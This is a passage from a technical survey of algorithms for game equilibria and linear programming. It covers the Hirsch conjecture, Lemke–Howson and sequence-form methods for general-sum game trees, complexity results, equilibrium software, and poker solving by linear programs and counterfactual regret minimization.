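The other big result of that day concerns the simplex method, which many solvers use for linear programs. The constraints of a linear program define a polyhedron, and if the program has an optimum and the polyhedron has corners, at least one corner is optimal. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along edges to corners that are at least as good until it can't improve. It needs at least as many steps as there are edges on the shortest path from its starting corner to an optimal one. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957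 that in *d* dimensions, any two corners of a polyhedron with *n* flat sides are at most *n* − *d* edges apart. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) notes that Hirsch's bound would have neatly explained why the simplex method rarely needs many steps.

Francisco Santos disproved the Hirsch conjecture in 2010 with a polyhedron whose longest shortest path exceeds Hirsch's bound by about 5%. This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allowed any fixed polynomial in *n* and *d* as the bound. OpenAI's paper disproves that too, by constructing families of polytopes (bounded polyhedra) in which some corners are farther apart than any fixed power of the number of sides. According to Huiberts, this remains true even if a single step may cross an entire face, as long as the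 face's dimension grows more slowly than any power of the number of sides.

So no rule for choosing the next edge can make the simplex method run in polynomial time on all linear programs if the method visits only exact corners. This doesn't affect the polynomial-time guarantee for game trees, which comes from the ellipsoid method and now also from the new algorithm. The theorem also doesn't produce a game tree on which the simplex method is slow, because the polytopes that arise from games have a special structure. In the polytope of one player's realization plans, any two corners are joined by a path with at most as many edges as the player has information sets. The corners are the player's reduced plans, and the path works down the tree, with each edge switching to the target plan's move and everything that follows it. This argument doesn't carry over to the combined program, which adds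 the unknowns *u* and the payoff constraints to the polyhedron.

The disproof matters little for practical solvers. The smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and practical versions of the simplex method don't keep to exact corners of the polytope. They shift the bounds of the constraints slightly before or during the run, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that the method can run in polynomial time with such perturbations. Together, that result and the disproof prove that perturbation speeds up the method. In a March talk, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts (2026) had described how assumptions taken from the manuals of real solvers lead to strong guarantees on running time, although the method is still much faster than theory can fully explain.

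## Nash equilibrium in general-sum game trees, from 1964

In a zero-sum tree, player 2 chooses their weights *y* to make player 1's best payoff as small as possible, because player 1's gain is player 2's loss. In a general-sum tree, player 2 has separate payoffs, given by a second matrix *B*, and lowering player 1's payoff may not help them. For example, the professor in the application game gets the highest payoff from accepting a student of type G, which also benefits the student. The zero-sum linear program therefore has the wrong objective, and changing the objective doesn't fix the program.

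### Two best responses at once

Each player's best response still solves a linear program, and the duality theorem still gives a test for it. The weights *x* are a best response to *y* exactly if some vector *u* satisfies

$$E^\top u \ge Ay \quad \text{and} \quad x^\top A y = e^\top u,$$

and *y* is a best response to *x* exactly if some vector *v* satisfies

$$F^\top v \ge B^\top x \quad \text{and} \quad x^\top B y = f^\top v.$$

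A Nash equilibrium must pass both tests at once, so *x* and *y* are both unknown and the two equations contain their products. Adding the equations gives $x^\top (A+B)\,y = e^\top u + f^\top v$, which generally still contains these products. In a zero-sum game, *A* + *B* is zero, so the products disappear and the condition is linear.

One can still put the products into a simple form. Since $Ex = e$, the first equation is the same as $x^\top(E^\top u - Ay) = 0$. Neither *x* nor the bracket has negative entries, so the sum can be zero only if each of its terms is zero. The same holds for player 2. With *r* and *s* for the slacks, meaning the gaps between the two sides of the inequalities, the equilibria of a two-player tree with perfect recall are the solutions of

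$$\begin{aligned}
&Ex = e, \quad Fy = f, \quad x, y \ge 0,\\
&r = E^\top u - Ay \ge 0, \quad s = F^\top v - B^\top x \ge 0,\\
&x_\sigma r_\sigma = 0 \ \text{ for every sequence } \sigma \text{ of player 1}, \quad y_\tau s_\tau = 0 \ \text{ for every sequence } \tau \text{ of player 2}.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear complementarity problem (LCP), a system of linear equations and inequalities in which at least one of each specified pair of nonnegative quantities must be zero. Here, that condition means a player may give a sequence positive weight only if its last move is as good as any other at that information set. The system grows in proportion to the size of the tree. For the game in which two players each see one of 20 cards and then bet or fold, it has 124 unknowns, not counting slack variables.

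If we knew which member of each pair is zero, only linear conditions would remain, and we could solve them with a linear program. But with 82 pairs, there are 2⁸² possible patterns of zeros to check.

### Every equilibrium of the application game ends in refusal

The application game is small enough to solve from these conditions directly. Let $a_X$ and $a_Y$ be the probabilities with which the professor accepts after each signal. The student has a bound $u_T$ for the choice of type, and bounds $u_G$ and $u_B$ for the choice of signal as a G and as a B:

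$$u_T \ge u_G, \quad u_T \ge u_B, \quad u_G \ge 4a_X, \quad u_G \ge 4a_Y, \quad u_B \ge 6a_X, \quad u_B \ge 6a_Y.$$

The professor's bounds after X are $v_X \ge 10x_{GX}$ for accepting and $v_X \ge 6x_{GX} + 6x_{BX}$ for refusing, and the bounds after Y are the same with Y in place of X. If a sequence has positive weight, its inequality must hold with equality.

Suppose the professor accepts at least one signal with positive probability, and let $m > 0$ be the larger of $a_X$ and $a_Y$. Then $u_T \ge u_B \ge 6m$. If the student picked G with positive probability, $u_T$ would equal $u_G$, which is $4a_X$ or $4a_Y$ and so at most $4m$. That is impossible, so the student always picks B. The professor then gets 0 from accepting a signal that the student sends and a positive payoff from refusing it, so the professor always refuses it. But then $u_B$ must equal the student's payoff from that signal,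 which is 0, and this contradicts $u_B \ge 6m > 0$. Hence the professor never accepts either signal, and $a_X = a_Y = 0$.

The professor therefore refuses both signals in every Nash equilibrium, and the payoffs are 0 for the student and 6 for the professor. There are infinitely many such equilibria, because the student gets 0 from either signal and refusing is optimal as long as $x_{GX} \le 1.5\,x_{BX}$ and $x_{GY} \le 1.5\,x_{BY}$. These conditions mean that, for each signal, the student sending it is a G at most three fifths of the time.

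### A pivot at a time

For larger games we need a procedure. Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published one for payoff tables in 1964. A small tree from the survey by von Stengel shows how it works. Player 1 can end the game with the move Out or go on. If player 1 goes on, player 2 chooses *l* or *r*, and player 1, who doesn't see that choice, chooses *S* or *T*. The reduced table is

| | *l* | *r* |
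|---|---|---|
| *S* | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| *T* | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Out | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

where *S* and *T* stand for going on first. Divide player 2's probabilities by player 1's expected payoff, and player 1's probabilities by player 2's. This step needs positive payoffs, which one can always arrange by adding a constant. The rescaled weights no longer add up to 1, but the best-response conditions become simple:

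$$\begin{aligned}
r_S &= 1 - 6y_r, & s_l &= 1 - x_S - 4x_O,\\
r_T &= 1 - 2y_l - 5y_r, & s_r &= 1 - 2x_T - 4x_O,\\
r_O &= 1 - 3y_l - 3y_r.
\end{aligned}$$

All ten quantities must be at least zero, and in each of the five pairs ($x_S$ and $r_S$, $y_l$ and $s_l$, and so on) one must be zero. Setting all the weights to zero satisfies these conditions but isn't an equilibrium, because no player plays any strategy. The method leaves this false solution by letting both quantities in one pair, here the pair of *T*, be positive. Each complementary pivot then raises one quantity from zero until another falls to zero, and the next pivot raises the partner of the one that fell.

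1. Raise $x_T$. The slack $s_r$ falls and reaches zero at $x_T = 1/2$.
2. Raise its partner $y_r$. The slack $r_S$ reaches zero at $y_r = 1/6$, before $r_T$ (1/5) and $r_O$ (1/3).
3. Raise $x_S$. The slack $s_l$ reaches zero at $x_S = 1$.
4. Raise $y_l$. The slack $r_T$ reaches zero at $y_l = 1/12$, before $r_O$ at 1/6.

Since $r_T$ belongs to the relaxed pair, every pair now satisfies its condition and the method stops. Dividing the weights by their totals gives player 1 probabilities of 2/3 on *S* and 1/3 on *T*, and player 2 probabilities of 1/3 on *l* and 2/3 on *r*. The payoffs are the reciprocals of the totals, 4 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

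The method cannot cycle. At each intermediate stop, exactly one pair has both members at zero, the pair whose member has just fallen to zero. Raising one member leads back to the previous stop, and raising the other leads to the next. The path therefore never forks, and because there are finitely many stops, it must end. Only the false solution and the equilibria can be endpoints. Each path has two ends, so the total number of endpoints is even. One of them is the false solution, so the number of equilibria is odd.

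This argument assumes that two quantities never reach zero together. In tables made from trees they often do, because moves in a part of the tree that play doesn't reach don't affect the payoffs. In the example, relaxing the pair of Out and raising $x_O$ brings $s_l$ and $s_r$ to zero together at 1/4, since player 2 gets 4 either way. If $s_l$ is treated as reaching zero first, the next pivot ends at the equilibrium in which player 1 plays Out and player 2 plays *l*, with payoffs 3 and 4. If $s_r$ is, the path ends at the mixed equilibrium found above. Programs break such ties with a lexicographic rule, which is equivalent to shifting the constants in the equations by tiny amounts of different sizes. The rule keeps the path unique, but it can determine which equilibrium the user gets.

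In 1965 Lemke generalized the procedure to other LCPs by adding an artificial unknown $z_0$ with a positive coefficient to all the conditions. If $z_0$ is large enough, the new problem has an obvious solution. The method lowers $z_0$ until some quantity reaches zero, raises that quantity's partner, and continues in this way until $z_0$ is zero and the original problem is solved. The path can also end in a ray, where the rising quantity grows forever without pushing any other to zero, and the method then finds no solution.

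### Wilson's plans on demand

The Lemke–Howson method, when applied to a game tree, updates a table with exponentially many rows and columns. Robert Wilson found in 1972 that one can run the method without writing the table down, by storing only the plans that currently have positive probability. The hard step is finding the slack that reaches zero first, because nearly all slacks belong to plans that aren't stored.

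When Wilson's method increases the probability of one of player 2's plans, it first raises it as far as the stored plans permit and takes the result as a trial strategy. It then computes player 1's best response to this trial, which takes one pass over the tree from the leaves to the root if player 1 has perfect recall. If the response earns no more than the plans player 1 is already using, the method accepts the trial. If it earns more, the step was too long, so the method adds the inequality for that plan, shortens the step and tests again, until no plan in the tree does better. Twenty years later, Koller and Megiddo's separation oracle for zero-sum trees used the same kind of pass.

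The stored list could still grow long, since Wilson had no bound on the number of plans in use. Koller and Megiddo published a bound in 1996. They showed that every mixed strategy can be replaced by one that mixes only a few plans and reaches every leaf with the same probability. This follows from the sequence form, where a player's realization plans form a polytope whose corners are the reduced plans. Any point in a polytope of dimension d is a weighted average of at most d + 1 corners. A player who sees one of 20 cards and then bets or folds has 41 sequences and 21 equations, so the polytope has 20 dimensions and 21 of the 1,048,576 plans are enough.

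The short mixture is easy to build in this case. The player assigns each card a betting probability. Before the deal, the player draws one random number between 0 and 1 and plans to bet with exactly those cards whose betting probability exceeds it. Each card is then bet with its intended probability, and the plan changes at most 20 times as the number goes from 0 to 1.

Koller and Megiddo added a routine to Wilson's method that trims the mixture in this way whenever it includes too many plans. They also used the bound to find all equilibria by enumerating the small sets of plans, which works even for players without perfect recall. But each pivot in Wilson's method may still require many passes over the tree, so the method is slow.

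### Lemke's algorithm on sequences

The sequence-form LCP doesn't require generating plans. But the Lemke–Howson method doesn't apply to it, because the method relaxes one pair, which means singling out one plan, and in a tree a plan usually consists of several sequences. In the example, going on and then playing *S* involves both the sequence "go on" and the longer one that ends in *S*, and neither can have weight without the other. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel therefore used Lemke's more general algorithm in a 1994 conference paper and a 1996 journal article, with the coefficient 1 for $z_0$ throughout.

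They had to prove that the path never ends in a ray, and the proof relies on the structure of the tree. One can subtract a constant from all payoffs so that none is positive, without changing any comparison between moves. Complementarity then implies that $z_0$ stays constant along a ray and that the changes in the weights are nonnegative and satisfy $E\,\Delta x = 0$ and $F\,\Delta y = 0$. So the empty sequence gains no weight, and neither does any sequence that continues it. Only *u* and *v* can still change, subject to $E^\top \Delta u \ge 0$ and $F^\top \Delta v \ge 0$. Working back from the last information sets to the root shows that neither $u_0$ nor $v_0$ can fall. But complementarity would require their sum to fall, so there is no ray.

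The algorithm finds an equilibrium of any two-player tree with perfect recall, and each pivot takes polynomial time. However, it always finds the same equilibrium, and the user has little control over which one.

### A path from any starting point

Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, gave the artificial unknown a meaning. The user supplies a starting pair of realization plans *p* and *q*, and the conditions become

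$$\begin{aligned}
&Ex + e z_0 = e, \quad Fy + f z_0 = f,\\
&r = E^\top u - A(y + q z_0) \ge 0, \quad s = F^\top v - B^\top (x + p z_0) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The strategies in play are $x + pz_0$ and $y + qz_0$. Each player follows the starting strategy with weight $z_0$ and uses the remaining weight for best responses to the other's current strategy. At $z_0 = 1$ both play the starting pair, and at $z_0 = 0$ they are in equilibrium. Because the strategies in play are always realization plans, the path cannot end in a ray, which makes the termination proof short.

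To trace such a path in the small tree, we start player 1 with probability 1/2 on Out and 1/4 each on *S* and *T*, and player 2 with even odds.

- Against even odds, *T* earns 3.5 and the other plans earn 3, so player 1 shifts weight to *T*. Player 2 responds with *r*. As $z_0$ falls, the probability of *r* rises, and at $z_0 = 2/3$ it reaches 2/3, where *S* is as good as *T*.
- Now $z_0$ stands still while player 1 moves weight from *T* to *S*, until *S* is twice as likely as *T* and player 2 becomes indifferent between *l* and *r*.
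- Both players now mix. Then $z_0$ falls to zero and the path ends at the equilibrium with payoffs 4 and 2/3.

If player 1 instead starts with probabilities 0.5 on Out, 0.4 on *S* and 0.1 on *T*, and player 2 starts with probability 0.9 on *l*, then Out and *l* are the best responses throughout, and the path leads straight to the equilibrium with payoffs 3 and 4. Paths can be less direct, as in von Stengel and colleagues' example, where $z_0$ falls to 9/16, rises to 60/77 and then falls to zero.

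If the starting pair gives every sequence positive weight, the final equilibrium is normal-form perfect. Its strategies remain best responses when both players make certain small mistakes, and in a two-player game this rules out dominated plans. The equilibrium can still prescribe unreasonable play in parts of the tree. For example, Out with *l* is normal-form perfect, but after a mistaken decision to go on, the two players would be in a small game whose only equilibrium is mixed.

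Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, closed that gap by requiring every sequence of *k* moves to have weight at least $\varepsilon^k$. They run Lemke's algorithm treating ε as a symbol for an arbitrarily small number, convert the result to behaviour probabilities, and let ε go to zero. The resulting play is reasonable at all information sets, whether or not the equilibrium reaches them. For zero-sum trees, linear programming finds a quasi-perfect equilibrium in polynomial time. This fixes a defect of the plain linear program, which neglects unreached parts of the tree. Koller and the computer scientist Avi Pfeffer had encountered the defect in 1997 with their game-solving program GALA. In their example, an optimal strategy keeps playing for $1 after a blunder by the opponent has put $10,000 within reach.

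### How much the sequence form saves

Von Stengel and colleagues also timed the same path-following method on the reduced table and on the sequence form. They generated binary trees in which the players alternate and each sees everything except the move just made, with random whole-number payoffs from 1 to 100. They used exact arithmetic on a 400 MHz Pentium. The times are averages over many games with 100 starting points each.

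| Depth of tree | Nodes | Reduced plans (player 1, player 2) | Size of LCP, table | Time, table | Size of LCP, sequences | Time, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 16, 8 | 26 | 0.017 s | 52 | 0.142 s |
| 6 | 127 | 16, 128 | 146 | 0.71 s | 100 | 0.89 s |
| 7 | 255 | 256, 128 | 386 | 25.4 s | 196 | 6.0 s |
| 8 | 511 | 256, 32,768 | 33,026 | too large | 388 | 49.8 s |
| 9 | 1,023 | 65,536, 32,768 | 98,306 | too large | 772 | 464 s |

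The table is faster for very small trees, since each pivot changes a whole plan and the method needs far fewer pivots (about 20 at depth 7, against 192 with sequences). The two methods take about the same time at around 127 nodes. At depth 8 the table no longer fits in memory, even though the experiments used trees in which many instructions drop out of a plan, which favours the reduced table. With sequences, the time grows about eightfold each time the tree doubles, so it is roughly cubic in the number of nodes. Part of this growth comes from exact arithmetic, because the numbers get longer as the tree grows, but Lemke's algorithm is unstable with floating-point numbers.

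The number of pivots stayed close to the size of the LCP, much as the simplex method behaves on linear programs. It is less clear how far this carries over to other games, because most equilibria of these random games were pure or mixed at only a few information sets, while good poker play mixes at many. At depth 9, the 100 starting points led to almost 99 different equilibria per game on average, with about 22 different distributions over the leaves. Computing one equilibrium of a general-sum tree therefore gives only one of many possible predictions.

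### Worst cases and hard problems

The Lemke–Howson method performs well in experiments, but von Stengel notes that it takes exponentially many steps on specially built games, including some zero-sum ones. In 2006 Rahul Savani and von Stengel constructed games on which the method's path is exponentially long whichever plan the user relaxes at the start, so trying every starting plan doesn't help.

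The PPAD results for payoff tables are evidence that no other method is fast on every game either. They apply to trees as well, because any two-player table is also a tree in which player 2 moves second without seeing player 1's move. Trees are therefore at least as hard as tables. They are no harder, because Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel's path through the sequence-form LCP puts the problem in PPAD. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (perfect) equilibrium for an n-player extensive form*, draws this conclusion by combining their algorithm with Chen and Deng's hardness proof.

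Finding the best equilibrium is harder. At every solution of the LCP, the players' payoffs are $u_0$ and $v_0$, so their sum is linear in the unknowns. If we fix which member of each pair is zero, a linear program finds the best equilibrium with that pattern. The extra difficulty comes from having to search exponentially many patterns. With the right pattern, we can easily check that some equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, so deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is in NP. Gilboa and Zemel's hardness proof for tables carries over to trees because every table can be written as a tree, so the problem is NP-complete for two players.

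### Three or more players

With three players, the equilibrium conditions no longer form an LCP. Player 3's expected payoff depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so even the best-response conditions are not linear in the opponents' strategies. Equilibrium probabilities can then be irrational, as in the following game. Players 1 and 2 each choose in or out, and player 3 chooses whether to bet, all without seeing the others' moves. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who goes in gets 1, plus 1 if the other also goes in, minus 4 if player 3 bets. Player 3 gets 1 for not betting. If player 3 bets, the payoff is 2 if both others are in and 0 otherwise.

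If player 3 never bet, both others would go in, and betting would be better. If player 3 always bet, both would stay out, and not betting would be better. So player 3 has to be indifferent, which requires 2*pq* = 1, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 go in. If player 1 went in for certain, *q* would be 1/2, and player 2 would be indifferent only if player 3 bet half the time. But then player 1's average payoff from going in would be 1 + 1/2 − 2, which is less than 0. By the same argument, player 2 can't go in for certain either. Both must therefore be indifferent, which requires *p* = *q*, so both go in with probability 1/√2. This is the game's only equilibrium. Although all the payoffs are small whole numbers, 1/√2 is irrational, so no algorithm can output the exact equilibrium probabilities as fractions.

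One can instead look for an approximate equilibrium. This can mean either strategies from which no player can gain more than some small amount δ by deviating, or strategies close to a true equilibrium. Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis had proved that with three or more players, strategies of the first kind may be far from any equilibrium unless δ has exponentially many digits. For game trees, Etessami showed that finding the first kind is PPAD-complete, and that finding the second is exactly as hard as it is for three-player tables.

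Etessami's proof treats each information set as if a separate agent controlled it, which keeps the formulas small. However, a player may gain only by changing several moves together. For example, a lone player might choose between stopping for a payoff of 0 and continuing, and after continuing choose between payoffs of 10 and −1. A player who stops, and would choose −1 after continuing, can't gain by changing either move alone but gets 10 by changing both. Etessami avoids this problem by first requiring every move to have a small positive probability, so that every information set matters, and then making that probability so small that the result must be close to a true equilibrium.

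*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) places the problem of computing an exact Nash equilibrium in FixP. This class, which Etessami and Yannakakis introduced, contains the problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a continuous function computed by a circuit of arithmetic operations. A fixed point is a point that the function maps to itself. The problem is FixP-complete for trees with three or more players, as it is for tables. Cheval and colleagues also show that, when the number of players is part of the input, deciding whether some Nash equilibrium reaches a given total payoff is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

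### Software for exact equilibria

Researchers today usually compute exact equilibria of small general-sum games with Gambit or Game Theory Explorer. Gambit is an open-source collection of solvers with a Python interface and a graphical editor for game trees. Its *Bibliography* lists Lemke and Howson's 1964 paper, the 1996 article on the sequence form, and work on numerical methods for games with more than two players, such as the global Newton method of Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson.

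Game Theory Explorer runs in a web browser, where the user draws the tree by clicking on nodes. Savani and von Stengel (2014) explain in *Game Theory Explorer* that its solver for two-player tables lists all equilibria by visiting the corners of polyhedra like those in the Lemke–Howson method. They put the practical limit at about 20 strategies per player. The limit lies there because, for a 20 × 20 table, each player's polytope can have up to about 40 million corners. A complete list is useful because a table can have surprisingly many equilibria. One 6 × 6 table has 75 isolated equilibria, which disproved a conjecture that such a table could have at most 63.

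Beyond this size, Savani and von Stengel recommend following a path with the Lemke–Howson or Lemke algorithm, possibly from several starting points. This usually finds an equilibrium in reasonable time, but it can't show that there are no others. Game trees soon exceed 20 strategies, since a bet-or-fold choice with five possible cards already gives a player 32.

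## The cost of the linear program in large games and the first iterative methods, from 1995

The linear program for zero-sum trees needs no search over patterns of zeros, and its size grows only in proportion to the tree, so it should handle much larger games than the exact methods for general-sum trees. It did so when researchers ran it on poker in the 1990s and 2000s, but on still larger games the solvers ran out of memory, even when the program's data took up little space. Researchers then turned to methods that store little more than the players' strategies.

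### Poker as a linear program

Koller and Pfeffer (1995), in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, used the sequence form in their program Gala. The user describes the rules of a game in a short script, and Gala builds the tree with its information sets, writes the linear program and passes it to the commercial solver CPLEX. For comparison, they also used Gambit to convert the same trees into payoff tables.

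One test game was Kuhn's simplified poker with a larger deck. With *k* cards, the tree has 9*k*(*k* − 1) + 1 nodes and each player has 4*k* + 1 sequences, but one player has 3^*k* plans and the other has 4^*k*. Eight cards give 505 nodes and 33 sequences per player, but a payoff table with 430 million cells. The table method failed before the trees reached 3,000 nodes. The sequence-form tests went up to about 25,000 nodes, or roughly 50 cards, and CPLEX solved even the largest of these poker programs in less than 10 seconds. Generating the program took longer than solving it. A second test game, a model of arms-control inspections, ran much more slowly at the same size, so the number of nodes alone doesn't determine the running time.

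In the eight-card solution, the first player bets fairly often with the lowest card, less often with the next, never with the middle cards, and often again with the highest. The bets on low cards are bluffs. They follow from the payoffs alone, since Gala contains no rule about bluffing.

Koller and Pfeffer expected to solve trees with hundreds of thousands of nodes soon, and by 1997 they had reached 140,000 nodes. They thought full-scale poker would stay out of reach, and suggested solving a simplified game that groups similar deals together.

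Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁸ positions. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues (2003) replaced it with several models of about 10⁷ positions each. They mainly used bucketing, which sorts all possible hands into a few groups by strength and potential and plays every hand in a group the same way. They also reduced the limit on bets per round from four to three, which barely changed the strategies. They rejected a limit of two because it changed the strategies radically.

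CPLEX's barrier method, an interior-point method, typically solved one of these models in less than a day, using up to two gigabytes of memory. This allowed six or seven buckets per player in each of three rounds. Billings and colleagues report that larger programs exceeded the available memory. They expected better LP techniques to allow only one or two more buckets, because with *b* buckets per player in each round, the two players' buckets can combine in *b*⁶ ways over three rounds. Going from six buckets to seven therefore makes the model about 2.5 times as large.

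The resulting programs were still much better than earlier ones, which any competent player could beat. Gautam Rao, one of the strongest online players of the time, played 7,030 hands against one of them and won 0.048 small bets per hand, a margin too small to be statistically conclusive. But a solution to a bucketed game comes with no guarantee in the real game, because it is an equilibrium only among players who cannot tell the hands in a bucket apart.

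In *Optimal Rhode Island Hold'em Poker*, Gilpin and Sandholm (2005) solved a smaller poker game without this loss. Rhode Island hold'em has one private card per player, two shared cards and three betting rounds, and its tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Their program merged hands only if exchanging them left the game unchanged. For instance, the ace of spades and the ace of hearts are equivalent before any shared card appears, so the 52 private cards reduce to 13 ranks. An equilibrium of the merged game is therefore also an equilibrium of the original.

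Without merging, the linear program would have had about 91 million rows and as many columns. Merging reduced this to about 1.2 million of each, with some 50 million nonzero entries. CPLEX's barrier method then took just under eight days and used 25 gigabytes of memory.

### Where the time and memory go

Storing 50 million numbers with their positions takes less than one gigabyte, so most of the 25 gigabytes was used to store something other than the game. The explanation lies in what a solver does in each step.

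At each pivot, the simplex method solves systems of linear equations with as many unknowns as the program has constraints. To do this quickly, it keeps a factorization of the current matrix and updates it. The number of pivots is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints, much as von Stengel and colleagues found for complementary pivots. When the tree doubles in size, the solver therefore needs about twice as many pivots, and each one takes longer. A program with 1.2 million constraints would need millions of pivots, which must run one after another.

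An interior-point method needs far fewer steps, typically between 20 and 100 even for large programs. It replaces the requirement that certain quantities be nonnegative with a penalty that grows without limit as they approach zero. For player 2's program, with slacks $r = E^\top u - Ay$, it minimizes

$$e^\top u - \mu\Big(\sum_\sigma \ln r_\sigma + \sum_\tau \ln y_\tau\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Fy = f,$$

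and gradually lowers μ to zero. Each step approximates the objective by a quadratic function and solves one large linear system for the best direction.

This system contains the matrix $A^\top D A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive weights. The entry for two sequences τ and τ′ of player 2 is nonzero whenever some sequence of player 1 shares leaves with both, even if τ and τ′ never occur in the same play. If one sequence of player 1 shares leaves with 1,000 sequences of player 2, it contributes 1,000 entries to $A$ but a million to $A^\top D A$. This is common in poker, since a player with one hand could be facing almost any other hand.

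Solving the system adds more entries. Eliminating an unknown links all the unknowns that appeared together with it, and each new link is a number to store. Solvers greatly reduce this storage by choosing an elimination order that creates few links. A completely filled triangular factor with 1.2 million rows would take nearly 6 terabytes. But 25 gigabytes still correspond to about 3 billion numbers, or about 60 for each nonzero entry of the program.

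### One pass over the tree

A first-order method avoids the linear system. It uses only the gradient of the expected payment, which is $Ay$ for player 1 and $A^\top x$ for player 2, and changes the strategies slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. Computing both vectors takes one pass over the tree. The method need not store *A*, because it can compute each payment from the rules when it reaches the leaf, and it keeps only a few numbers per sequence.

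The disadvantage is that a first-order method needs many more steps than an interior-point method, and it only approaches the solution. We can measure how close it has come by letting each player respond optimally to the other's current strategy. The gap is

$$\max_{x'} x'^\top A y - \min_{y'} x^\top A y'.$$

It adds up what the two players could gain by deviating, so it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. One more pass computes it.

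Some early methods combined the two approaches. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) presents a "double oracle" algorithm that keeps a short list of strategies for each player. It solves the small game formed by these lists, finds each player's best response in the whole tree, adds the two responses to the lists and repeats. This is close to Wilson's method of generating plans on demand. A refined version can be stopped at any time with a usable answer, and McMahan compared it with CPLEX on abstracted poker.

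### Regret minimization

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced the method that soon dominated computer poker. Regret is how much better a player would have done in hindsight with the best fixed strategy. Suppose two players play a zero-sum game for *T* rounds with strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of their sequence weights. The average regrets are

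$$R_1 = \max_{x'} x'^\top A \bar y - \frac1T \sum_t x_t^\top A y_t, \qquad R_2 = \frac1T \sum_t x_t^\top A y_t - \min_{y'} \bar x^\top A y'.$$

In the sum $R_1 + R_2$, the payoffs from actual play cancel, leaving the gap of the average strategies. If both regrets go to zero, the average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium, even though the strategies in individual rounds may keep fluctuating.

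What remains is to keep regret low without listing all plans. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) does this separately at each information set. For a move *c* at information set *h*, reached by the sequence σ, let

$$w_{hc} = (Ay)_{\sigma c} + \sum_{h'} V_{h'}, \qquad V_h = \sum_c \beta_{hc}\,w_{hc}, \qquad r_{hc} = w_{hc} - V_h,$$

where β holds the player's current move probabilities and the sum runs over the information sets the player can reach next. These equations have the same form as the best-response dual, with the current average in place of the maximum. The value is "counterfactual" because it counts how likely chance and the opponent are to allow *h*, but assumes that the player tries to get there.

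The algorithm adds up $r_{hc}$ over all rounds so far. In the next round, the player chooses among the moves with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If no total is positive, the player chooses among all moves with equal probability.

This is enough because a player's total regret splits up. Switching from the current strategy to an alternative *x′*, with move probabilities β′, changes the player's payoff in a round by exactly

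$$\sum_h x'_{\sigma(h)} \sum_c \beta'_{hc}\, r_{hc},$$

where σ(*h*) is the sequence leading to *h*. The weights $x'_{\sigma(h)}$ are at most 1, so over all rounds the gain is at most the sum, over the information sets, of the largest total at each set or zero if that is negative.

The game solved by hand in the section on zero-sum trees has value 13 and illustrates the method. In round 1 all moves are equally likely, and player 1's counterfactual values are 3 for *U* and 1 for *V*. The average is 2, so the regrets are +1 and −1. At the earlier choice, *L* is worth 1 and *R* is worth that average of 2, so their regrets are −0.5 and +0.5. The values of *C* and *D* are 9 and 8.5, so their regrets are +0.25 and −0.25. In round 2, player 1 therefore plays *R*, *U* and *C* with probability 1, while player 2, for whom the payments are costs, switches to *q* and *s*.

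| Round | *R* | *U* | *C* | *p* | *s* | Gap of the averages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 7/8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.06 |

The gap need not shrink in every round. After round 2, player 1's largest totals are 0.5 for *R*, 1 for *U* and 3.75 for *D*. They add up to 5.25, or 2.625 per round. Player 2's regret is 1.25 per round, and the gap is the sum of these two per-round values, 3.875.

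The method must average sequence weights, not move probabilities, as with any lottery over strategies. After two rounds this gives *U* a probability of 5/6, whereas averaging its move probabilities would give 3/4.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret after *T* rounds is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\, N \sqrt{m}}{\sqrt T},$$

where Δ is the range of payoffs, *N* the player's number of information sets and *m* the largest number of moves at any of them. Reaching a gap ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Geoffrey Gordon had already published a regret-minimizing method that works on realization plans, but it has to solve a quadratic program in every round. CFR needs only additions and divisions.

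For Texas hold'em they kept the complete betting structure and sorted the cards into up to ten buckets per betting round. With ten buckets the game has 1.65 × 10¹² states but only 57 million information sets. Each set has at most three moves, and storing a regret total and an average weight for every move takes less than three gigabytes. To save time, they sampled one combination of buckets for the two players in each iteration and updated only the 18,496 states it could lead to. A single processor core completed about 750 iterations per second.

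| Buckets per round | Game states | Rounds | Hours | Exploitability (thousandths of a small bet per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,646 billion | 2 billion | 326 (four processors) | 2.2 |

Exploitability here is the amount a perfect opponent could win per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750. The number of rounds needed grew in proportion to the number of information sets, much more slowly than the general bound suggests. After 200 million rounds, the ten-bucket program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet it was exploitable by less than 13.

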